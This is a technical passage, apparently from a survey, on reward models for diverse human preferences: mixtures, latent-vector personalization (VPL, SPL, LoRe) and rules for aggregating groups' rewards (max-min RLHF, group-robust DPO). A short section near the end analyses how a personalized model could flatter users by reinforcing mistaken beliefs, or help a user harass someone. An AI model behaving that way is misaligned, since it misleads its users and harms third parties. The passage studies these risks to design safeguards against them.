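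Pick-a-Pic is a more realistic test because it contains human choices between AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues compared PAL with PickScore, a reward model trained on the first version of the dataset. About 58% of the newer version's test pairs overlapped with that training data, so the researchers also reported results on the other 42%. On those pairs, PickScore predicted 68.0% of choices. PAL predicted 70.0% when trained on the first version and 70.5% when trained on the newer one. PAL has only 6.3 million trainable parameters, while PickScore has roughly a billion parameters in total.

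These are good results for a small model, but they are not evidence that PAL captured different tastes. Chen and colleagues report that PAL could beat the previous best model even with one prototype, which gives everybody the same reward function. They suggest that standard datasets contain little real disagreement because developers give annotators strict rubrics and monitor their performance, and because a few users supply a large share of the data. The choices of annotators who follow a rubric reflect its criteria more than their own preferences. Most pairs of images may also differ mainly in quality, or random error may hide differences in taste. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

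Chen and colleagues created a clear conflict by adding color filters to some of the Pick-a-Pic images and simulating one group that preferred red tones and another that preferred blue. When the data had one filtered pair for every original pair, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. The 2024 version of the paper also reports competitive accuracy on a dataset built from Anthropic's personas, where researchers again constructed the differences between people. So PAL has shown its largest advantage over single-reward models on data where researchers created the disagreement themselves.

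### Mixtures that depend on context

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train a mixture without annotator identifiers by letting the prompt determine the weights:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

A network called a router outputs the weights $f_k(x)$. For example, it might give more weight to a reward function that favors technical depth when the prompt is about programming.

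Shen and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an "irreducible error" when groups differ. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one chooses a response over another 90% of the time while the other group chooses it 10% of the time. A single model predicts 50% and has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that is given each annotator's group would have a loss of 0.33. But a mixture that is given only the prompt and responses also predicts 50% for this pair and has the same loss as the single model. It needs more information about the annotator's preferences to do better.

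MiCRo gets this clue in a second stage, from context such as a user's instructions, demographic information or interaction history. For each new comparison, the Hedge algorithm multiplies the weight of each reward function by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the function gave to the observed choice and $\tau$ controls the size of the step. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. At $\tau=1$, this is EM's E-step for a single comparison. For example, if two functions start with equal weights and give the choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, their weights at $\tau=1$ become 73% and 27%. The router learns to predict the updated weights from the prompt and context, so it can also predict weights for new contexts.

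Shen and colleagues report that the full method matches methods trained with full supervision. However, two of their three training datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, can't be used to test whether it finds groups of people. Both contain ratings of each response on several qualities. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each quality into a separate set of comparisons, removed pairs in which the same response won on every quality, and mixed the rest. The hidden "subpopulations" in this data are criteria for judging responses. Separating criteria is useful because a user could ask for more of one and less of another, but it doesn't show how many people care about each criterion or who they are.

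### How many groups?

Developers cannot choose the number of groups by likelihood alone, because adding a reward function to a mixture always lets it fit the training data at least as well. The extra function can simply copy an existing one. Chakraborty and colleagues fixed the number in advance, and Shen and colleagues treat it as a setting for the developer to tune. Chen and colleagues recommend cross-validation, in which developers try several numbers and keep the one that best predicts comparisons left out of training. When their simulated data contained several prototypes, modeling more than one raised accuracy by about seven points, and having more comparisons per person made the true number easier to identify.

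Another approach is to put a prior on the number of groups. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new groups to appear but makes them less likely as the data grow. Under this prior, the expected number of groups for $m$ comparisons is roughly $\gamma\log(1+m/\gamma)$. With 10,000 comparisons, this is about five groups at $\gamma=0.5$ and about one at $\gamma=0.1$, so the developer's choice of $\gamma$ still influences how many groups the model finds. The data can override the prior if they contain enough evidence.

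Chawla and colleagues mainly study language models, which they asked to compare the same items many times. They also fitted their mixture, which allows for random answers, to human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, represents choices that protect children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, represents choices that protect lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15%. Because the mixture draws a new component for each comparison, these weights are shares of comparisons rather than people, so the fit can't show whether 26% of participants consistently protect executives or most participants do so occasionally.

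A component can represent confusion rather than a value or taste. When Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models which of two American cities has more people, four of the models needed several components to fit their answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third out of 50 cities in two components and 41st in its dominant one, although there is only one correct ranking. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. In a mixture fitted to human annotators, a shared misconception could likewise look like a shared preference.

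If preferences vary continuously, there may be no right number of groups. For example, scores in the Community Alignment survey formed a single hump on each value dimension. A mixture can approximate such a population by dividing it into pieces, but more data tends to justify more pieces, and people near a boundary may have more in common with people just across it than with the rest of their group.

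### Bad starting points

Even with the right number of groups, EM may not find the best reward functions. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), which applies a related algorithm to mixtures of DPO policies, proves that under certain assumptions training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective to first order. This guarantee is weak because a mixture whose reward functions are all copies of the best single reward function is also a stationary point, even though it doesn't separate people into groups.

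Developers therefore start the reward functions at different places. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which adapts the algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF, first fits one reward to everybody and then starts each group at a random point around it. The algorithm stops when people no longer change groups. A different random start could give different groups, so a common precaution is to run EM many times and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. This takes a lot of compute when each reward function is a large neural network.

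Hard assignment adds another risk, because a reward function that isn't the best fit for anyone's choices gets no data in the next M-step and may never recover. MiCRo adds a penalty that is smallest when its router gives all the reward functions equal weight. With two functions, moving the weights from 50:50 to 90:10 adds about 0.18 to the loss per comparison, which is substantial when random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The penalty keeps every function in use, but it also discourages giving a small group a small weight.

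### Small groups and similar groups

Small groups are at a disadvantage in the E-step. If only 10% of people belong to the detail group, the annotator whose choices had likelihoods of 0.448 and 0.072 has a 41% probability of belonging to it, down from 86%. This estimate is correct given only three choices, but it leaves the detail reward with less data from the group's own members and more from outsiders. Three more choices like the first three would raise her probability to 81%, so collecting more comparisons per person helps small groups in particular.

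A mixture model may also fail to give a small group its own reward function. Suppose 4% of people choose the detailed response 10% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 90% of the time. On other prompts, the majority divides evenly between people who choose a formal response 70% of the time and people who choose it 30% of the time. The developer allows two reward functions, and each person judges many pairs of both kinds. Separating the 4% improves the average log-likelihood of comparisons about detail by about 0.065, while dividing the majority over formality improves the average for comparisons about formality by about 0.08. The mixture with the higher likelihood therefore splits the majority over a mild difference and leaves the minority with a reward function that contradicts its preference about detail. A third function would solve the problem here, but a real population has many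 mild differences, and extra functions could fit those instead.

Groups are also hard to separate when they mostly agree. Chawla and colleagues tested this by generating choices from mixtures with known scores and trying to recover the scores. They varied the number of components, the correlation between the components' scores and the share of random answers. Recovery failed when many components had highly correlated scores. It also failed when random answers dominated, regardless of the number of components. In one example with five components, estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.95, but most of the error was in the two smallest components. They describe recovery as faithful with up to four components, although the tests they report used one, two, three and five. The data came from the same kind of model they fitted, so recovery would probably be harder with real choices.

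Two groups disagree on fewer pairs when their scores are more strongly correlated. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$ between groups, the groups prefer opposite items in a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs. This share is 50% when the scores are uncorrelated and about 20% at a correlation of 0.8.

Someone who makes 15 comparisons would then see about three on which the groups disagree. If she sides with her own group on 70% of such comparisons, and the developer already knows both groups' rewards, assigning her by the majority of those three choices would put her in the wrong group 22% of the time. With 65 comparisons, close to the median in Community Alignment, she would see about 13 on which the groups disagree, and the error rate would fall to 6%.

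## How do reward models adapt to a single person?

If tastes vary continuously, describing each person individually may work better than sorting people into groups. Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than most people will make. Researchers therefore train one large model on everyone's choices and give it a short list of numbers that describes the person.

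### Inferring a person from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers called a latent vector, $z$. An encoder network takes several of the person's comparisons between responses and outputs a bell curve for each entry of $z$. The reward function takes a value drawn from each curve as extra input, so it can score the same response high for one person and low for another. To serve a new person, a developer asks her for a few comparisons and runs the encoder once, without further training.

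Nobody knows the right $z$ for anyone, so the encoder and the reward function have to learn together from the choices. The exact probability of a choice averages over every possible $z$, which is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid \mathcal D_i)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D_i}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\mathcal D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

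The outer average runs over people, and $\mathcal D_i$ is the set of comparisons by person $i$. The encoder outputs $q(z\mid\mathcal D_i)$, a distribution over vectors that might describe person $i$. The logarithm is the usual Bradley-Terry term, except that the scores now depend on $z$. The last term penalizes the encoder's output for differing from a shared prior $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian centered on zero. At $\kappa=1$, the objective is a lower bound on the true log-probability of the choices.

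The penalty discourages the encoder from scattering people across distant parts of the space, where the reward function would have no training data for newcomers. An entry with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 matches the prior, so it carries no information and adds nothing to the penalty, while an entry with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82. But Poddar and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.0001 or 0 in their language experiments, so the penalty had little or no effect in them.

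### Putting people's rewards on one scale

The scale of rewards fitted this way can vary arbitrarily between people. If someone always picks the response she prefers, a reward gap of 10 between two responses fits her choices hardly any better than a gap of 5, so which one the model learns depends on accidents of training. This is a problem when a developer trains a single policy that takes $z$ as an input, because the people with the largest rewards have the most influence on training.

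Poddar and colleagues replace each raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer this response to others in the data:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

Suppose one person's rewards for three responses are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 0, 10 and 20, so the gap between best and worst is ten times larger for the second person. If we convert each reward to the response's average probability of beating the other two, the values run from 0.19 to 0.81 for the first person and from about 0 to 1 for the second. These values are close to each person's own Borda count, so the conversion also limits how much a very strong preference can matter. Whether it is fair to compare people on this scale is a separate question that arises when they have to share one policy.

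### Robots and simulated users

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated robots whose users wanted different outcomes. In a maze, two users wanted the robot to reach different goals. A robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, and a household robot had to put a bowl in one of five. Another robot had to tidy kitchen objects by function or by material.

In every task, VPL policies succeeded more often than policies trained on a Bradley-Terry reward or on the distributional rewards of Siththaranjan and colleagues. In the maze, VPL did about as well as an oracle that knew each user's goal. VPL kept its advantage with ten goals in the maze and with 100 users in the bowl task. The converted rewards worked better in the maze than the raw ones, and dividing each person's rewards by their average ruined the policy.

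The encoder's uncertainty helps a developer choose which questions to ask. A question that everyone answers the same way reveals nothing about $z$, so Poddar and colleagues chose the questions they expected to reveal the most. Policies then did equally well with half as many answers.

For language, they built a small dataset called Pets, in which two simulated users both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats. They also used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user cares about one of these qualities and picks the response that scores higher on it. The table shows how often each reward model predicted a user's choice.

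| Data | Language model | Bradley-Terry | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The two-user test made it easy to identify the user. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed, so any one answer would be enough to tell them apart. The encoder saw eight answers, drawn from a fixed pool of questions (only 16 questions for Llama). The test therefore shows that one network can hold two reward functions and switch between them, which is a more limited ability than inferring a stranger's tastes.

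The four-user result is weaker than it looks. Poddar and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model only on the choices of the user who valued honesty, and it predicted 77% of that user's choices. If the other three users are about as predictable, VPL closed only a third of the accuracy gap between one shared reward model and four separate ones.

VPL tolerated some careless answers. It still beat the other methods when a quarter of the answers given to its encoder were reversed. When half were reversed, which makes the answers uninformative, it matched the Bradley-Terry model.

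### When the reward model ignores the person

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can end up using the same reward function for everyone. When this happens, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every person, and the reward function ignores $z$. Researchers had already seen this problem, called posterior collapse, in other models with latent vectors.

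The penalty can cause collapse by itself. At $\kappa=1$, identifying which of two equal groups a person belongs to adds a penalty of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, on average. If the groups choose a response 90% and 10% of the time, knowing the group lowers the loss per comparison by only 0.37, so the objective is higher when the model ignores the person. But Kim and Kim used penalty weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, and VPL still collapsed in every setting with four types of user. With two types, it collapsed at the smallest weight but not at one ten times larger, so the penalty is probably not the main cause.

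Kim and Kim suggest that sparse, noisy choices about complicated texts make $z$ unreliable during training. A flexible reward function can reduce its loss by using the text alone, so it learns to ignore $z$.

To investigate, they invented a fictitious counterpart for each annotator who made the opposite choice in every pair. In a collapsed run, the encoder produced the same output for both. In a healthy run, the means had opposite signs and the variances were about equal. This makes sense because reversed choices reveal just as much about someone's taste but show the opposite preferences.

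Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) trains the encoder to behave like this. Let $\mu$ be the vector of means for a real annotator and $\ell$ the logarithms of the variances. SPL adds a small multiple of the following loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{guide}}=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The term with $\mu$ is therefore 1 if the annotator and her opposite have the same means, and 0 if their means are exact opposites. The term with $\ell$ is 0 if the encoder is equally uncertain about both. Kim and Kim set $\eta$ to 0.1.

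SPL makes two further changes. It passes each draw of $z$ through two transformations that shift and rescale it, which allows more complicated distributions than a bell curve. To control them, the encoder outputs an additional vector $c$, which SPL splits into

$$c_d=\tfrac12(c-c_{\text{swap}}),\qquad c_s=\tfrac12(c+c_{\text{swap}}).$$

Reversing the annotator's choices flips the sign of $c_d$ and leaves $c_s$ unchanged. The shift depends only on $c_d$ and the rescaling only on $c_s$, which keeps the direction of a preference separate from background information. SPL also uses $z$ to adjust the reward function's internal representation of the response, whereas VPL concatenates the two.

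The table shows accuracy on simulated UltraFeedback users for two sizes of Llama 3. Kim and Kim used different models and much larger datasets, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues.

| Method | Two types, 3B | Two types, 8B | Four types, 3B | Four types, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
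| SPL | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

VPL's vector can avoid collapse and still not help predict what people want. In the two-type runs shown here, around 90% of the vector's entries varied between users, yet VPL predicted choices no better than a Bradley-Terry model.

With four types, removing the guidance loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5% for the smaller model, but only from 62.2% to 62.1% for the larger one. The fictitious annotators may still matter for the larger model, because SPL also uses them to split $c$. Replacing that split with a standard transformation lowered the larger model's accuracy to 60.6%.

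SPL's advantage also shrinks when the encoder has little data about each user. With two to four comparisons per user, the smaller model predicted 58.1% of choices correctly, against 56.9% for Bradley-Terry. New users will probably provide this little data, since few will answer many questions before using a chatbot.

### A few weights on shared reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do without an encoder. They train $B$ reward functions that everybody shares and describe each person by how much weight she gives to each:

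$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y),\qquad w_{ib}\ge 0,\quad \sum_b w_{ib}=1.$$

LoRe is short for low-rank reward modeling. Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. If every row is a blend of the same $B$ rows, the table has rank at most $B$. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict ratings from a few examples. PAL's blends of prototypes are closely related, and Bose and colleagues show that the second version of PAL is a special case of LoRe's formula.

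Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit the shared functions and everyone's weights at the same time. It averages the loss within each person first, so prolific annotators don't dominate. For a new person, as with PAL, the developer fits only that person's weights. In the experiments, each shared function was a weighted sum of 4,096 features from an existing reward model. Fitting such a function to one person alone would mean estimating 4,096 numbers, but fitting a person's weights on five shared functions means estimating only four free numbers.

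Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with other methods, which they ran themselves, on people who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new person | Bradley-Terry | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

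The PersonalLLM test suits LoRe particularly well because its simulated users are weighted blends of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The Reddit choices come from real people, but only 40 of them, and LoRe beats Bradley-Terry on them by 2.4 points.

The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices both for people in the training data and for new people, using about four comparisons per person. Four comparisons are often too few to reveal someone's preference. For example, a person who prefers detailed responses 70% of the time would still choose them in two or fewer of four comparisons 35% of the time. LoRe's accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons, which suggests that the weights captured something personal. But part of its 10-point lead over Bradley-Terry could come from better shared functions. Researchers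 could measure that part by predicting each user's choices with another user's weights and checking how much of the lead remains.

A developer still has to turn personal rewards into responses. Bose and colleagues propose training one language model for each shared reward function and combining the models according to the user's weights. They note that the output is hard to test because the people in an existing dataset aren't available to judge new responses.

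### Should a model fit each person?

People comparing answers sometimes choose one because it agrees with what they already believe. Suppose 20% of people hold a mistaken belief, and everyone picks the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time. The correct answer gets 68% of all choices, so a shared reward favors it. But a mistaken person's own reward favors the wrong answer by $\log 4$, or 1.39. At $\beta=0.1$, if the reference policy gives both answers equally often, a policy optimized for that reward would give the wrong answer about a million times as often as the correct one. Averaging everyone's choices prevents this here because most people hold the correct belief.

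Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalized model could flatter its user, and suggest that developers list topics on which the model should not adapt. LoRe's formula offers another safeguard because its weights can't be negative. If every shared function scores the correct answer higher than a wrong one, no user's weights can reverse the order. But LoRe learns those functions from people's choices, so a function could reward agreement with the user. Developers would need to test each function on questions with known answers.

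Personalization can also reinforce opinions that are neither right nor wrong. If a model learns that a user likes secular advice and then offers her only secular advice, her later choices can't show that she has changed her mind. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models trained toward one value became worse at answering from the opposite side on request. Those models had one-sided training data, though, whereas a shared policy that takes $z$ as an input would train on many people's views. A developer could also keep varied responses in the comparisons. Wu and Bodhwani point out that repeated observations help distinguish lasting preferences from changes over time.

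Privacy is harder to reconcile with accuracy. Unlike methods based on demographic profiles, VPL and LoRe don't require anyone's age, religion or politics, which is an advantage. But choices between responses about faith or abortion can reveal what someone believes, and the user's vector summarizes those choices. Kim and Kim present the separate clusters that different types of user form in SPL's latent space as a success. If real people clustered this way, anyone with access to their vectors could identify each person's type. LoRe's weights for each user are only a few numbers, so they could be kept on the user's own device, which might reduce the risk.

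Personalized reward models can also harm people other than the user. Someone who wants help harassing a former partner will prefer the response that helps, and a reward model fitted only to his choices would not penalize that response. In a pooled reward model, other annotators' disapproval would lower the response's score.

To address such problems, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that governments set limits for all models, companies add their own, and users personalize a model within both. The paper also argues for personalization, since without it a small pool of crowdworkers sets the standard for everyone. Limits would address the harassment example better than they would address flattery, which can occur on any topic. People who disagree about where the limits belong would still have to share them, so personalization cannot settle every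 conflict of values.

### Accurate predictions and fair representation

A method that predicts most users' preferences well may still represent the population badly. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75% for a majority of 90% and lowers it from 50% to 45% for everyone else. Average accuracy rises from 68% to 72%, although predictions for the minority are now worse than guessing. Wu and Bodhwani recommend interpreting overall and subgroup results together. In this example, an average that weights both groups equally would stay at 60%, and the accuracy for the worst-served group would show the loss.

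The people in the test may also differ from those the model will serve. Bose and colleagues excluded PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 judgments. These exclusions are understandable because personalization needs data, but they remove the people it is most likely to fail, those who use a chatbot rarely or give little feedback.

Accuracy is also measured only on the responses people were offered. Models rarely write traditional responses unless asked to, so a reward model could correctly predict every choice between two secular responses even if religious users would have preferred a traditional one they never saw.

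Finally, users may need to know what other people think. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If a chatbot gave each resident the answer she already favored, its answers across the city would match the population's views exactly, but no resident would learn why her neighbors disagreed. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it, because accuracy for individuals does not show that a model covers the range of views in a population.

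## How should one model serve people who want different things?

Personalization is not always possible. A chatbot may have no information about a new user, or several people may read the same answer. In these cases, even a developer who knows exactly what each group wants must decide what the model should do.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, separate learning each group's rewards from combining those rewards into one policy. Learning them is a statistical problem that more data helps to solve, but how to combine them is a moral choice that more data can't settle. Standard RLHF makes this choice implicitly, because fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons already combines their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes methods with an explicit rule for combining preferences as not yet settled practice.

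Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half of people value three answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons produces a three-way tie. If the developer keeps the two rewards separate, a rule that protects the worse-off half selects B, which is worth ½ to everybody. Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each half ½ on average, but one half would get nothing each time. A developer choosing a rule for combining preferences therefore also has to decide whether a fair chance of a good answer is as good as a guaranteed decent one.

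### Three meanings of pluralism

The developer doesn't always have to pick one side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani apply them to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical population, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

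| Aim | What the model does | What a test should check |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all three positions in one answer | Whether the answer covers the views that people hold |
| Steerable pluralism | Argues from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | Whether the answer follows that priority faithfully |
| Distributional pluralism | Favors broad expansion in 50% of its answers, exemptions in 30% and no change in 20% | Whether these shares match the population's |

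An Overton-pluralistic response, named after the Overton window of publicly acceptable political ideas, covers all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. This approach suits requests for advice, but not requests for a one-word answer or a finished speech. If the developer counts too many answers as reasonable, the model will present fringe claims as if they were on a par with better-supported ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that language models struggle to do this.

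Steerable pluralism lets the user choose the perspective a model answers from. A steerable model follows a stated perspective, whereas the personalized models of the previous section infer a user's tastes from her choices. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. The model may also stereotype people, for example by overlooking differences among members of a religion when told to answer as one of them.

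Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating a population, such as to test a survey before sending it to real people. It is harder to defend for answering individuals, because a resident who asks for advice in the car-free streets example would receive one of three opinions at random. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a proportional model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious target population.

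Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that tested one or more of these aims against a defined group of real people, and only four concerned Overton pluralism. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Feng and colleagues, combined answers from several community-specific models and needed another model to summarize them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

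### Equal approval from each side

An answer can mention every view and still treat one unfairly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test called maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible from each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on every side. A developer can measure this by showing draft answers to people from each side.

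Suppose 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents approve of one draft about car-free streets, while 60% of each side approve of another. Stray's test selects the second. Now suppose 75% of supporters and 65% of opponents approve of a third draft. A strict requirement of equal approval rules out the third draft, even though more people on both sides approve of it than of the second. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. On that reading, the third draft wins because at least 65% of each side approve of it.

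Stray rejects a simpler standard, that a model should never change anyone's political opinions. He cites a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues in which conversations with language models shifted people's voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A model trained to have no such effect might learn to hide important facts or argue against good reasons for changing one's mind. Equal approval allows persuasion as long as people on each side think the answer treats them fairly.

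Approval rates are easier to compare between sides than learned rewards, because every approval counts as one. But one side may apply a stricter standard of fairness, or withhold approval to get a more favorable answer. Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. If a side with 5% of the population counts as much as one with 95%, a small group gains a lot of influence by being recognized as a side.

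### Rules for choosing a single answer

Sometimes the model has to give a single answer, such as a slogan or a recommendation. Suppose 80% of people belong to one group and 20% to another, and the two groups value three possible answers as shown below. For now, assume we can compare these numbers between groups.

| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Weighted average | Lower of the two values | Weighted Nash product |
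|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **8.2** | 1 | 6.3 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 6.0 |
| Z | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 4 | **7.0** |

The utilitarian rule maximizes average utility and picks X. The max-min, or egalitarian, rule maximizes the utility of the worst-off group and picks Y. The Nash rule, named after John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the groups' utilities, here each raised to the power of the group's share. For Z, this gives $8^{0.8}\times4^{0.2}\approx 7.0$. A product falls sharply when any factor is close to zero, so the Nash rule avoids leaving a group with almost nothing while still counting the other groups' gains.

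All three rules belong to one family. If group $u$ has weight $w_u$ and gets utility $v_u$, we can write

$$W_\alpha=\Big(\sum_u w_u\,v_u^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the average, letting $\alpha$ approach 0 gives the Nash product, and letting it fall toward $-\infty$ gives the max-min rule. Lower values give more priority to whoever has less. In the example, X wins when $\alpha$ is above about 0.3, Z wins between about −3 and 0.3, and Y wins below about −3. A developer who wants some protection for minorities can choose an intermediate value instead of max-min.

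A proportional lottery chooses each group's favorite answer with a probability equal to the group's share of users, so users get X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time. Everybody has the same chance of determining the answer. The average utility is 9.2 for the majority and 2.0 for the minority, which is better for the minority than always giving X but worse than always giving Z.

The best-known argument for the average is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* summarizes. Suppose individuals and society both make consistent choices under uncertainty, society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, and society treats individuals symmetrically. Then society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. But treating individuals symmetrically has a clear meaning only if their utilities are already on a common scale, and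 the theorem doesn't supply one.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues apply the max-min rule to language models. After MaxMin-RLHF has learned a reward function for each group, training repeats the following steps:

1. Generate responses with the current policy and calculate their average reward under each group's reward function.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
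3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the policy starts by giving X, Y and Z equally often. The average reward is 8 for the majority and 3.7 for the minority, so the first update uses the minority's reward and shifts the policy toward Y. As Y becomes more common, the two averages approach 6, though the KL penalty may stop the policy from changing before they reach 6.

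In the film-review experiment with GPT-2, one simulated group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues then tested a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on three pairs of simulated groups with conflicting preferences. In one pair, group P1A wanted answers written for schoolchildren and group P1B wanted answers written for PhD students. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. In the 10:1 row, the B groups are the minority.

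| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over a single reward trained on 10:1 data, without lowering the majority's. This was possible because both groups could prefer the new answers to the original model's. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the group rewards from equal numbers of users, so a single reward trained on 1:1 data seems the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the minority groups gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. All three differences favor max-min training,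 but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the max-min rule and how much from balanced data.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes. Max-min training served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. With a smaller share, training still prioritized the minority, but the group's reward model was based on too few comparisons to estimate its preferences accurately.

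Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy resembles LoRe, but with a set of weights for each group instead of each person. A small group then needs data only to estimate its few weights. They report improvements of up to 20% in win rate over MaxMin-RLHF across tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue. The method depends on the groups having something in common. If a minority cares about a quality that nobody else notices, the majority's data won't help the model learn it.

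### Group-robust preference optimization

DPO has its own version of worst-case training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, calculate the DPO loss separately for each group and train the policy to minimize the highest one:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g).$$

The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each step, it multiplies the weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. For example, two groups might start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. With a step size of 1, the worse-served group's weight would rise to 60% after one step and, if the losses stayed the same, 88% after five. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so a group with little data doesn't lose influence for that reason alone.

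Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Compared with ordinary training, the group-robust version improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and reduced the differences between countries. They acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. They also warn that strict worst-case training can lower average performance, and they provide a setting to balance worst-case and average performance.

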